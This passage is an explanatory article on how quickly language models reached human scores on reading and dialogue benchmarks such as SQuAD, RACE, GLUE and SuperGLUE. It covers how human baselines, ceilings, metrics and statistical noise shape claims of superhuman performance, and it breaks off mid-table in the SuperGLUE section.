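# Benchmark saturation in language understanding: how fast models reach human scores on reading and dialogue tests

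## What reading and dialogue benchmarks measure, and where human scores come from

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Reading benchmarks pair a text with questions about it. Dialogue benchmarks ask questions about a conversation or require the system to continue one. Benchmark developers usually publish a human score alongside the first machine scores, and a public leaderboard then tracks how newer systems close the gap. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to its ceiling, and to each other, that their scores no longer reliably show which is better.

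### Three formats

In answer extraction, the system copies its answer from a text. If the text includes the sentence "The Holm ferry leaves from the old east pier at nine," the answer key for the question "Where does the ferry leave from?" might be "east pier". Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, built a well-known test of this type, with 107,785 question-answer pairs on Wikipedia articles. The system gets no list of options, so blind guessing scores only 1.3% on their test set, but the answer always appears in the text.

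In multiple-choice tests, the correct answer need not appear in the text. Suppose a woman suggests taking the nine o'clock ferry, and a man replies that he gets seasick. The question asks how the man feels about the plan, and the options are that he likes it, that he would rather travel another way, and that he has already bought tickets. The second is correct, though almost none of its words appear in the dialogue. *DREAM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2019) contains 10,197 questions of this kind, collected from exams for Chinese learners of English. Each has three options, so random guessing scores about a third. Only about 16% of the correct answers appear word for word in the dialogue.

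The same conversation can also test a system without a question. In this task, called response selection or next-utterance prediction, the system sees the man's remark and picks the woman's next line from four candidates: "Then let's look at the trains", "Great, I'll book us two seats on deck", "What a pity you missed the boat", "So you go sailing every weekend?" All four are on topic, but only the first makes sense. For *MuTual*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2020) had annotators rewrite listening-exam questions into candidate replies like these. Random guessing picks the right reply a quarter of the time.

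*Advances in Multi-turn Dialogue Comprehension* (Zhang and Zhao, 2021) sorts dialogue datasets by the form of the response. One form is the free-form answer, which a system writes in its own words.

### Accuracy, R@1, exact match and F1

Multiple-choice tests are scored by accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. In response selection, systems rank the candidate replies instead of picking one, so the score is R@k, the share of correct replies ranked in the top k. When each conversation has only one correct reply, R@1 is the same as accuracy. An R@1 of 40% is much more impressive with ten candidates, where chance is 10%, than with four, where chance is 25%.

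Extracted answers need something more forgiving, since two people can mark slightly different stretches of text and both be right. Exact match gives a point only when the answer is identical to a reference answer, apart from punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Say the reference is "east pier" and the system returns "the old east pier". Without the article, the system's answer has three words, two of which are in the reference, so its precision is 2/3. Both reference words appear in the answer, so its recall is 2/2, or 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

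F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 2/3 × 1 / (5/3) = 0.8

The same answer scores 0 on exact match. Where a question has several reference answers, Rajpurkar and colleagues take the best F1 among them, then average over all questions. The choice of metric affects human scores as well as model scores. On the SQuAD test set, humans scored 77.0% by exact match and 86.8% by F1, and most of the mismatches came from extra or missing phrases rather than real disagreement about the answer.

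### How systems prepare for a test

Many of the high scores on these benchmarks come from systems trained in two rounds. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes the version that much later work copied.

The first round is pretraining, in which the network processes a very large amount of ordinary text. For BERT, this was about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. The training program picked 15% of the word pieces at random and hid most of them. The network predicted what belonged there, and each error led to a small adjustment of its parameters (the numbers inside it). BERT was also trained to predict whether one sentence followed another in the source. The text can be so large because nobody has to label it. Other models, including the one that Sun and colleagues adapted for DREAM, learn by predicting the next word instead.

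The second round of training, fine-tuning, starts from the pretrained parameters and uses labelled examples of one task. For multiple choice, the program joins the conversation, the question and one option into a sequence, which the network scores. It repeats this for each option and picks the one with the highest score. Training raises the correct option's score relative to the others. For extraction, the network scores every word as a possible start and a possible end of the answer. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining. Devlin and colleagues could fine-tune for SQuAD in about half an hour on a single Cloud TPU, one of Google's AI processors. So once someone had published a pretrained network, a small team could try it on a new benchmark almost at once.

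Labelled examples can still be scarce. DREAM has 6,116 training questions, while *RACE* (2017), a reading benchmark that Guokun Lai and colleagues built from similar English exams, has 87,866. Multi-task training uses the larger dataset to try to improve results on the smaller one. In joint training, each step draws a batch of examples from one of several datasets to train a shared network, often with a separate output layer for each task. In staged training, the network trains on the large dataset first and then on the target dataset. Either way, the system trains on more data than the benchmark supplies, so its score is not directly comparable with that of a system trained only on the benchmark's own training set.

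### Who the humans were

"Human performance" on a benchmark is usually the score of a small group of people on a sample of the questions. For GLUE, a collection of sentence-level language tasks, Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman hired crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online (*Human vs. Muppet*, 2019). Each worker practised on 20 examples per task, and those who scored below 65% did not continue. For most tasks, the rest then labelled 500 random test examples. For several tasks in *CLUE* (2020), a Chinese counterpart, annotators practised on 30 to 50 items, discussed their mistakes, and then labelled 100. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues found that the human baselines for most tasks in SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, came from people answering 100 questions. That was as little as 3% of the test set, while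 the systems answered all of it.

The human score also depends on how the organisers combine the answers. Some average the individual scores, and others take a majority vote on each question and score the vote. The two methods can give very different results. If five readers each get 85% of a set of yes/no questions right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 97% of the time. Real readers tend to get the same questions wrong, so the gain is usually smaller. Pooling answers without a vote does not necessarily change the score. In *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (2025), a study of implied meaning in Slovene, volunteers answered 50 items each, and accuracy was about 85% both per person and on complete tests pieced together from several people's answers.

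To calculate SQuAD's human score, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least three answers to each question, treated the second as the human's attempt, and checked it against the others. Systems are checked against all the answers, so they have one more answer to match than the human attempt did. Declerck and colleagues conclude that this procedure probably understates what people can do, and they also suspect that low pay reduced some human scores, on SQuAD and elsewhere.

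Annotators' preparation may affect human scores the most. *See What LLMs Cannot Answer* (2024) reports several human scores on one test, SC-G4. Untrained annotators scored 81% on 20 items. After training, they averaged 90.2% on 100 items, or 92.5% without the one who failed the qualifying round. In the formal annotation, they scored 96.7%. These scores come from different batches of questions, and the last is probably too high because it compares the annotators' first-round labels with an answer key made by checking and revising those same labels. Even so, whether a system scoring 91% beats people depends on which human score is used.

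### The average reader and the ceiling

None of these is the highest score a reader could get, because tests contain bad questions. Suppose 4 of a test's 200 questions are flawed because two options fit equally well or none does. A perfect reader can count on 196 correct answers, so the ceiling is 98%. If real readers average 190, or 95%, they lose four questions to these flaws and six to their own mistakes.

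A system that scores 97% on this test does better than the average reader but still gets at least two sound questions wrong. A system that scores 99% must agree with the answer key on some of the flawed questions, either by luck or because it has learned the habits of whoever wrote the key. With three options per question, a perfect reader who guessed on the four flawed questions would average about 98.7%.

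Crowdworkers scored 73.3% on a sample of 500 RACE questions. Lai and colleagues doubted that every worker had read the long high-school passages carefully, so they also checked by hand which questions were valid, meaning unambiguous and with a correct answer among the options. They called the valid share, 94.5%, the ceiling, which is about 21 points above the crowdworkers' score. Declerck and colleagues report that by 2023 the best system on the RACE leaderboard was almost 20 points above the human baseline. If that baseline is the crowdworkers' 73.3%, the system scored roughly 93%, slightly below the ceiling.

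A ceiling is also an estimate. Zyrianova, Kalpakchi and Boye (2023), in *EMBRACE*, re-examined RACE and found that a considerable number of its questions did not meet basic requirements for a reading test. Papers also use the word "ceiling" differently. Sun and colleagues follow the RACE definition and report the ceiling (98.6%) separately from the average score of two annotators (95.5%), both on a quarter of the questions. Cui and colleagues use "ceiling performance" for the 93.8% that three language-processing experts scored on MuTual, which is an ordinary human score.

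### How much of a score is noise

Even with a perfect key, a score depends on which questions happened to end up in the test. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes the relevant uncertainty as the variation one should expect on new questions from the same source. For right-or-wrong questions, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error, where p is the score and n the number of questions:

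SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 900 questions and a score of 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 900) = 0.01, or one percentage point. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 88% to 92%. MuTual's test set is close to this size, with 886 questions according to *FCM* (2021), a paper on a model for the task. A human score of 90% from 100 questions has a standard error of three points and an interval from about 84% to 96%, so the human score on a leaderboard is often less precise than the model's.

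The gap between two systems' scores carries the uncertainty of both. If both score near 90% on separate sets of 900 questions, each score has a standard error of about one point, and the standard error of the difference is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points. The gap then has to reach about 2.8 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Miller recommends comparing systems question by question on the same test, which reduces the uncertainty because systems tend to miss the same questions. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the standard error falls to one point and the required gap to about two. Leaderboards that list only total scores don't allow this comparison. Without it, a 2-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within the noise, according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such comparisons.

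Several questions in a reading test may share a passage. A system that misreads the passage can get them all wrong, so the test provides less independent evidence than the number of questions suggests. On real results, Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but raised it by only a tenth on the high-school part of RACE.

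### Two meanings of saturation

Writers on benchmarks use "saturation" in two senses. Declerck and colleagues use it to mean that model scores match or exceed the human score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that the field has no agreed definition, and propose one that doesn't depend on human scores. Under their definition, a benchmark is saturated when the top systems are statistically indistinguishable and score close to its ceiling.

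A test can stop distinguishing between the best systems before or after they pass the human score. Suppose a test has 900 questions, a ceiling of 98% and a human average of 85%, and three systems score 88%, 92% and 96%. All three have passed the human score, but the gaps between them are larger than the noise, so the test can still rank them. Now suppose the human score is a majority vote of trained readers, at 97.5%, and the best five systems all score between 96.2% and 96.8%. None has reached the human score, but their scores are too close for the test to rank them.

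The second definition is more useful for deciding whether a test is still worth running, because it doesn't depend on who the human readers were. The other event can be called "reaching the human score." Akhtar and colleagues also distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top systems are tied well below the ceiling, say at 70%, and a better method could separate them again. They admit that the two are hard to tell apart in practice because reliable estimates of a ceiling are rare. Their saturation index uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling.

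## SQuAD: models pass the human score at finding answers in a text

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, came out in June 2016. Systems passed its published human score on exact match in January 2018 and on F1 that September. A harder version, SQuAD 2.0, came out between those two dates, and systems passed its human score within ten months. This history is unusually easy to follow because Stanford's official leaderboard gives a date for every score. Teams also had to submit their programs, so other researchers could later run the same systems on new questions.

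### Writing the questions

Rajpurkar and colleagues randomly selected 536 articles from the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles with the highest PageRank, a measure based on links between pages, and extracted 23,215 paragraphs. Crowdworkers earned $9 an hour and had about four minutes per paragraph to write up to five questions and highlight the answers in the text. The interface reminded them to use their own words and blocked copying and pasting, because a question that repeats the passage is easy to match to the right sentence.

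One passage describes precipitation as water vapor "that falls under gravity", and the question is what causes precipitation to fall. To answer "gravity", a reader has to see that "under" indicates a cause. Most questions require some rewording of this kind, but Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled 192 questions by hand and found that only 13.6% required information from more than one sentence.

They divided the articles at random, with 80% for training and 10% each for development and testing. Version 1.1, which most systems used, has 87,599 training questions, 10,570 development questions and 9,533 test questions. The test articles are new to the system, but they come from the same encyclopedia, and the same kind of crowdworker wrote the questions. Anyone can download the development set, but the test set is secret, and teams submit executable code for the official evaluation, as Rajpurkar,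 Koo and Liang (2017) describe in *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab*.

### Human scores from 81 to 95

SQuAD's human score comes from crowdworkers who were advised to answer five questions in two minutes. The version 1.1 leaderboard lists this score as 82.3% exact match and 91.2% F1, about five points higher than the version 1.0 scores given earlier. People who wrote that a system had beaten humans at SQuAD were comparing it with the version 1.1 figures.

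*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) acknowledges that these human scores are probably too low because they rely on a single person's answers. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) reports a human score of 92.6% F1 on development questions, using the majority answer of three crowdworkers.

The crowdworkers also had no feedback, so they could not learn how much detail a SQuAD answer usually includes, which a system learns from tens of thousands of training examples. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) gave people some of this preparation. Three of the researchers each answered 500 training questions, compared their answers with the key, and then took about 1,000 development questions, averaging 95.1% F1. They were motivated specialists, so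 their score doesn't represent an average reader, but it is a fairer comparison for a system trained on the same material.

A different procedure can also lower the human score. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a similar test on news articles, reports a human F1 of 80.7% on SQuAD, compared with the 90.5% published at the time. Estimates of human F1 on SQuAD therefore range from about 81% to 95%, depending on who answered and how the researchers scored them.

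### From 51% to 93% F1 in 28 months

The first serious baseline was a logistic regression model, which used simple features such as the words that a question shared with a sentence. It scored 51.0% F1 and found the right sentence 79.3% of the time, so much of the remaining difficulty lay in choosing the right words within the sentence. Neural networks overtook it within months. The table shows the leaderboard from then on. An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks whose predictions are combined.

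| Date | System | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Logistic regression (version 1.0) | 40.4 | 51.0 |
| August 2016 | Match-LSTM | 60.5 | 70.7 |
| November 2016 | Dynamic Coattention Networks (ensemble) | 71.6 | 80.4 |
| November 2017 | BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo (ensemble) | 81.0 | 87.4 |
| 3 January 2018 | r-net+ (ensemble) | 82.7 | 88.5 |
| 26 September 2018 | nlnet (ensemble) | 86.0 | 91.7 |
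| 5 October 2018 | BERT (ensemble) | 87.4 | 93.2 |
| May 2019 | XLNet | 89.9 | 95.1 |
| July 2021 | ANNA | 90.6 | 95.7 |
| | *Published human score* | *82.3* | *91.2* |

F1 rose by almost 30 points in the first five months but by only seven in the following year. r-net+, from Microsoft Research Asia, was the first system to pass the human exact match score, and a system from Alibaba did so two days later. Both were still more than two points below the human F1 score, which a system first passed almost nine months later.

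The order makes sense, because people lost most of their exact match points over extra or missing words. A system that has learned which words the answer key usually includes can raise its exact match score relative to people's without understanding the passages any better, but it gains less on F1.

nlnet reached this milestone nine days before BERT, the pretrained Google model that people often associate with it. BERT passed the human score by a larger margin and with a simpler method. Its ensemble beat nlnet's by 1.5 F1 points, and a single BERT network (91.8%) scored slightly higher than the nlnet ensemble. Pretraining had helped before BERT. DocQA, one of the stronger systems of 2017, scored 81.0% F1 on its own and 85.8% with ELMo, an earlier pretrained language model that supplied extra input to a network built for the task.

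Devlin and colleagues tested which parts of BERT's pretraining mattered, using a smaller version with 110 million parameters. With the full procedure, it scored 88.5% F1 on the development set. Without the task of predicting whether one sentence follows another, it scored 87.9%. When they also had the network predict words from left to right, so that it could use only the text before each word, the score fell to 77.8%. Such a drop is plausible for this task, since whether a word begins the answer often depends on the words after it. Adding a layer that read in both directions during fine-tuning raised the score only to 84.9%. The larger version of BERT, with 340 million parameters and the full procedure, scored 90.9%.

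Devlin and colleagues also trained BERT's leaderboard entries in stages, fine-tuning the network on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with supporting texts, before SQuAD. They report that skipping TriviaQA lowered the score by only 0.1 to 0.4 F1 points. SQuAD already had so many training questions that a second labelled dataset added little.

XLNet, another pretrained model, matched the three trained readers' score of 95.1% in May 2019. Only two later entries scored higher. XLNet's exact-match score is 0.7 points below that of the leader, ANNA, a gap that could be due to chance on a test of 9,533 questions. SQuAD 1.1 was probably saturated in both senses by then, since the top systems were so close together and level with careful human readers.

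It is less clear how far the models were from the ceiling, because estimates of how many questions are ambiguous differ. In their hand-labelled sample, Rajpurkar and colleagues judged 6.1% of the questions ambiguous, either because they disagreed with the crowdworker's answer or because more than one answer was possible. Miller and colleagues applied the same categories to a sample of 192 questions and found 1.6% ambiguous.

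### Questions that the passage does not answer

Every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer in the passage, so a system can do well by choosing the text that best fits the question, without checking that the passage supports it as the answer. For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues kept the existing questions and added 53,775 that have no answer in the passage.

Crowdworkers also wrote the unanswerable questions. Each question had to mention things from the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one crowdworker asked for the name of a 1937 treaty on whale hunting. The passage mentions the treaty without naming it, then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A system that looks for the name of a law near the word "treaty" will return the Bald Eagle Protection Act, but the correct response is to abstain. Rajpurkar and colleagues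 checked 100 of the new questions and found that 93 were unanswerable.

About half of the test questions are unanswerable. A program earns full marks on these by abstaining and zero by giving any answer, so one that always abstains scores 48.9% F1 on the whole test. The best system in the paper, DocQA with ELMo, scored 66.3%, which is closer to that score than to the human score of 89.5%. The same design scored 85.8% on SQuAD 1.1.

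Systems scored higher when the unanswerable questions were generated automatically. Rajpurkar and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. One paired existing questions with other paragraphs from the same article, and the other swapped names, numbers and antonyms in existing questions. The best systems scored 83.0% and 89.6% F1 on these versions, compared with 67.6% on the SQuAD 2.0 development set. The crowdworkers' questions seem to have been harder partly because the paragraphs contained tempting wrong answers. When systems or people wrongly answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the ones the crowdworkers had planted.

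The gap between the best system in the paper and the human score grew from 5.4 F1 points on SQuAD 1.1 to 23.2 on SQuAD 2.0. Part of this growth comes from a change in how the human score was measured. For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and took a majority vote, while the older score relied on one person's answer. A vote would probably have widened the SQuAD 1.1 gap as well. Still, most of the growth reflects worse performance by the system, whose score fell by almost 20 points.

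The new gap lasted less than ten months. The first leaderboard results date from 30 May 2018. By September, nlnet had reached 77.1% F1, and in November BERT reached 83.1%. To let BERT abstain, Devlin and colleagues treated "no answer" as one more possible answer, located at a special marker in front of the text. BERT gave a real answer only if its score beat the "no answer" score by a margin they tuned on the development set.

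Other teams then built on BERT, often adding a separate check on whether the question had an answer. On 20 March 2019, an ensemble from a joint laboratory of the Harbin Institute of Technology and the company iFLYTEK passed both human scores, with 87.1% exact match and 89.5% F1. Its lead in F1 was only 0.02 points, practically a tie. By late July, the best system was 1.4 points ahead. The highest score on the list, 93.2%, dates from June 2021.

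These scores come from systems that researchers had fine-tuned for SQuAD. In May 2024, the newest entry on the leaderboard was from September 2023 and ranked well below the top. The leaderboard covers one generation of specialised systems and is a poor guide to the general-purpose models of 2026.

### Adding a sentence to the passage

While SQuAD 1.1 scores were still rising, Jia and Liang tested whether systems did more than match words. They ended the passage with an extra sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it, and left the question and its answer unchanged.

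In the main procedure, a program first changes the question's meaning by replacing names and numbers with similar ones and some other words with their opposites. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution. The program then picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, such as "Central Park", and combines it with the altered question to form the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers correct the grammar, which can produce several versions, and other crowdworkers remove any that contradict the original answer. The procedure then tests the system on each remaining version and keeps the one that lowers its score the most.

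Jia and Liang ran this test on 1,000 development questions with 16 published systems. Average F1 fell from 75.4% to 36.4%, and none of the systems performed well. They examined four of the systems closely and found that 96.6% of the new errors were answers taken from the added sentence. The systems had evidently learned to look for a sentence that resembled the question, even if it was about a different company.

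People did better than the systems, though their F1 still fell from 92.6% to 79.5% under the same procedure. Most of that drop has little to do with the distractors, since only 27.3% of the new human errors came from the added sentence. The procedure keeps the worst result from as many as five versions, so it also picks up the occasional slips people make on any passage. A fairer comparison uses one version picked at random. On this test, human F1 fell by 3.4 points, to 89.2%, while the 16 systems fell by almost 29 points on average, to 46.6%.

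Distractors lowered scores even when they made no sense. In another experiment on four systems, a search program built ten-word strings from common words and words in the question, choosing the words that most lowered the system's expected score. Average F1 fell from about 76% to 6.7%. This test is less realistic because the program needs repeated access to the system's probabilities, and a string that misled one system often lowered another's score much less.

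Jia and Liang then tried to fix the problem by training the BiDAF system on passages with distractor sentences added. Its score on the main test rose from 34.8% to 70.4%, close to its normal level. But when they put the distractor at the start of the passage and used different fake answers, the retrained system scored only 39.2%, barely above the original's 34.3%. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

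All of these systems predate BERT. Miller and colleagues later ran the main test on over 100 leaderboard systems, including BERT and XLNet. Each extra point on SQuAD generally came with about 1.5 extra points on the altered passages, so the gap narrowed as scores rose. But systems with similar SQuAD scores could differ considerably on the altered passages, so the SQuAD score was only a rough guide to this weakness.

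### New questions from Wikipedia and elsewhere

Distractors are artificial, and a system might fail on them but still do well on ordinary text. Miller and colleagues also worried that the leaderboard might overstate how well systems could answer new questions. Teams had been submitting systems to the same test for years, keeping the changes that raised the score and dropping the others. Some of those changes might have helped only by luck on those particular questions, a problem researchers call adaptive overfitting.

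To test for it, Miller and colleagues repeated the original procedure as closely as they could. They drew 48 new articles from the same list of 10,000, using the text as it stood around June 2016. Crowdworkers wrote questions with the same interface and instructions, for the same inflation-adjusted pay. The researchers then built three more test sets the same way from *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, matching the length of the passages to SQuAD's. Each of the four sets has between about 7,900 and 10,100 questions. The researchers ran over 100 leaderboard systems, exactly as submitted, on all four sets, and the three trained readers answered about 1,000 questions from each.

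The table gives the loss in F1 points compared with SQuAD 1.1.

| New test set | Average system | BERT (large) | Trained readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 11.5 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 11.9 | 3.0 |

On the new Wikipedia questions, the systems lost little, and their ranking hardly changed. The newest systems also kept almost all of their gains over earlier ones. If teams had been overfitting, those gains should have been much smaller on the new questions, because the newest systems had benefited most from years of repeated testing. The best systems did lose slightly more than the weakest. This could be a faint sign of overfitting, but it is more likely that the new questions are slightly harder, since XLNet and the trained readers both fell 2.7 points from 95.1%, and the readers had not been tuning themselves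 to the old test.

The results for Reddit and Amazon may seem to contradict this, but a system's loss on a new test can have several causes. Miller and colleagues split it into three parts. Let A be the score that a system would get on an unlimited supply of questions made like the original ones, and B its score on an unlimited supply made from the new kind of text. Then:

old score − new score = (old score − A) + (A − B) + (B − new score)

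The first part is overfitting, the amount by which the old test overstates the system's performance. The second is the effect of changing the text. The third is chance in which new questions were included, typically within 0.6 points either way on the new Wikipedia set.

Overfitting to SQuAD can explain very little of the 17.4 points lost on Amazon reviews. The points a system gained by overfitting to the old test should disappear on any new test, whatever text it uses. But on new Wikipedia questions, the average loss was only 1.5 points. The rest of the loss on Amazon reviews must therefore come mainly from the change of text. The systems could answer new questions about Wikipedia, but much of that skill did not transfer to product reviews.

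The same reasoning explains how systems could do well on new Wikipedia questions and still fail Jia and Liang's test. Ordinary encyclopedia passages rarely contain a sentence that closely imitates the question but is about something else. Matching words therefore works on both the original test and a new one of the same kind, so the new test won't show that a system relies on it.

The trained human readers scored only about three points lower on the Reddit and Amazon questions than on SQuAD, so harder questions can't be the main explanation for the models' lower scores. XLNet had matched these readers on SQuAD, but on Amazon reviews it scored 81.7% and they scored 92.1%. A variant called XLNet-123, which was within 0.2 points of XLNet on SQuAD, scored 85.7% on Amazon reviews, a four-point difference that didn't show up on the saturated test.

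Systems that scored higher on SQuAD also scored higher on text from outside Wikipedia. Each extra point on SQuAD went with about 1.2 extra points on Reddit text and 1.4 on Amazon text, so better systems had smaller drops. BiDAF, an older design, scored 21 points lower on Amazon text than on SQuAD, compared with 12 points lower for BERT.

The reason these texts are so much harder for the systems is unclear. Miller and colleagues checked whether the new sets had different types of answers, more complicated differences in wording between question and passage, or questions that needed more reasoning. On Reddit, scores fell by 14 points. The mix of answer types predicted a loss of two to three points, the wording about two, and the reasoning categories almost none. Broader training helped at least one system, Delphi, which was trained on six question-answering datasets. On Reddit and Amazon, it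 beat every system trained only on SQuAD but remained well below the human readers. Several other systems with similarly broad training showed little or no improvement.

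## GLUE and SuperGLUE: a benchmark and its harder replacement

SQuAD tests one skill in one format, so a team could do well by designing a system just for that format. In 2018, a group led from New York University released GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), which combines nine existing datasets into a single score to reward systems that work on many tasks. Systems passed the human average on GLUE after little more than a year. The group then assembled a harder collection, SuperGLUE, and systems passed its human average at the end of 2020.

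### Nine tasks in one score

Each of GLUE's nine tasks uses single sentences or pairs of sentences. Four test inference, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Three require judging how close two sentences are in meaning, one whether a sentence is grammatical, and one whether a sentence's tone is positive or negative. The tasks count equally toward the score, although their training sets range from 634 examples to 393,000.

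The tasks also use different metrics. Most use accuracy or F1, but the grammar task uses the Matthews correlation, which is about 0 for answers unrelated to the correct ones and 100 for perfect answers. The human score of 66.4 on that task therefore doesn't mean that people judged two-thirds of the sentences correctly. The overall GLUE score combines these metrics, so it isn't a percentage of correct answers either.

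In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman estimate the human average on GLUE at 87.1, based on the majority vote of five crowdworkers on each example. They call this estimate conservative, and an earlier study of the grammar task gives some support for that, since linguistics PhD students scored 71.3, almost five points more than the crowdworkers.

On 24 May 2019 the best system on GLUE was BigBird, a variant of BERT, which scored 83.9, 3.2 points below people. The whole gap came from one task, WNLI, which tests whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to and has fewer than 150 test examples. People scored 95.9 on it, while BigBird scored 65.1, no better than a program that always gives the most common answer. On the other eight tasks, the average works out at 85.9 for people and 86.2 for BigBird.

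Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues explain in *SuperGLUE* that part of the trouble with WNLI was that the same sentence often appeared in the training and development sets with opposite answers, so a system that memorised its training examples could score far below chance. Within a few months, researchers found a way to generate extra training examples, and the best WNLI score rose to 90.4. That increase alone adds 2.8 points to a GLUE average. By early July 2019, XLNet had reached 88.4 on GLUE, 1.3 points above the human score.

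The systems' largest lead over people was on QQP, a set of question pairs from the website Quora, labelled by whether they ask the same thing. BigBird scored 72.7 F1 and people 59.5. The labels are hard to predict from common sense. A question about preparing for a job interview is labelled the same as one about preparing for a first job interview, but two questions about which countries offer Indian students free education are labelled different, where one mentions Europe. The systems could learn such patterns from 364,000 labelled pairs, while the crowdworkers had only 20. When Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT on only 1,000 pairs, its F1 fell from 72.1 to 55.8, below the human score.

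They also looked at only the examples on which all five workers agreed, to leave out unclear ones. People's average rose to 93.7 and BERT's rose from 80.5 to 83.5, so the gap grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. Some of that growth is automatic, because people are more likely to be right when they agree. Declerck and colleagues note that systems scored lower on the unanimous examples than on the full test for some tasks, and take this as a sign that the systems had learned quirks of the datasets. The scores give little support for that interpretation, because BERT's fell only on WNLI, where it had never done better than always giving the most common answer, and on one of the two measures for another task.

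GLUE's diagnostic set, which doesn't count towards the average, gives better evidence of a weakness. Experts wrote its sentence pairs to test particular features of language, such as double negation. In mid-2019, systems had already passed the human average on GLUE, but their correlation score on the diagnostic set was 0.42, compared with 0.80 for people.

### Choosing tasks that BERT failed

For SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues wanted tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do and current systems could not. They issued a public call, received about 30 proposals and discarded those with unsuitable licences or formats. They then tested BERT and crowdworkers on the rest. The appendices of *SuperGLUE* (2019) list some of the tasks they rejected. On PAWS-Wiki, a test of whether two similarly worded sentences mean the same, BERT scored 91.9% and the crowdworkers 84%. On GAP, a pronoun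 task, BERT's 91.0 F1 was too close to the crowdworkers' 94.9.

SuperGLUE has eight tasks, including the two hardest from GLUE. Tasks qualified only if BERT scored clearly below humans, so the initial gap of about 20 points was not typical of language tasks in general.

Three of the eight are reading tasks:

- **BoolQ** pairs yes/no questions that people typed into Google with passages from Wikipedia. One question is whether Barq's root beer is a Pepsi product. The passage doesn't mention Pepsi, but it does mention that the Coca-Cola Company bottles the drink, so the answer is no.
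- **MultiRC** gives a paragraph, a question and a list of candidate answers, any number of which can be right. In one paragraph, a girl invites five friends to her birthday party, one of them is sick, and all five turn up. The question is whether the sick friend recovered. One metric is F1 over all the candidates. The other, exact match, counts a question only if the system judges every candidate correctly. People scored 81.8 on the first and 51.9 on the second.
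- **ReCoRD** gives a news article and a further sentence with a name missing. The system picks the name from those in the article.

Wang and colleagues took SuperGLUE's human baselines for four tasks from earlier papers: MultiRC, ReCoRD, RTE (an inference task) and WiC (a word-meaning task). For the other four, they hired crowdworkers at an average of $23.75 an hour. The workers practised on up to 30 examples with the answers available, and only those who scored at or above the median went on. Five of them then labelled each of 100 random test examples, or all 146 for the pronoun task WSC, and the majority vote became the human answer. The average human score over all eight tasks is 89.8.

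### From 69 to 90

BERT averaged 69.0 on SuperGLUE in the benchmark's original paper. Fine-tuning it on related datasets before training it on the benchmark's own tasks raised the average to 71.5. On RTE, for example, BERT's accuracy rose from 71.6% to 79.0% when Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on MultiNLI, a much larger inference dataset.

The SuperGLUE paper came out in May 2019, and Facebook AI (2019), one of the partners, announced the benchmark and its leaderboard on 14 August. By then RoBERTa, Facebook's retrained version of BERT, had passed the human score on the benchmark's MultiRC task. In October 2019 Google released T5, a much larger pretrained model with 11 billion parameters. It scored 89.3 on the January 2021 leaderboard, half a point below the human score.

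*DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that Microsoft's model of that name was the first to pass the human average, scoring 89.9 on 29 December 2020. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and kept a word's content and position in separate vectors, where BERT adds the two together. According to Endicott, in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*, Google passed the human average first, when its T5 + Meena system scored 90.2 on 5 January 2021. A DeBERTa ensemble overtook it the next day with 90.3. The two accounts are compatible if Endicott counted only the ensemble's score for DeBERTa.

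Esposito and Zhang (2026) write in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that models reached superhuman performance on SuperGLUE within eighteen months of its introduction, a claim they credit to an earlier paper on another benchmark. This applies only to the average score, which had passed the human level by 29 December 2020. That date is sixteen and a half months after the leaderboard launched and almost twenty months after the SuperGLUE paper, so the claim holds only if counted from the leaderboard.

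### Above people on three tasks, below them on five

The table gives the scores of single systems. For tasks with two metrics, it shows their mean, which is also used in the SuperGLUE average.

| Task | What the system decides | BERT | T5 | DeBERTa | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes or no to a question about a passage | 77.4 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 89.0 |
| MultiRC | Which candidate answers are right | 47.0 | 75.7 | 76.0 | 66.9 |
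| ReCoRD | Which name fills the gap | 71.7 | 93.8 | 94.3 | 91.5 |
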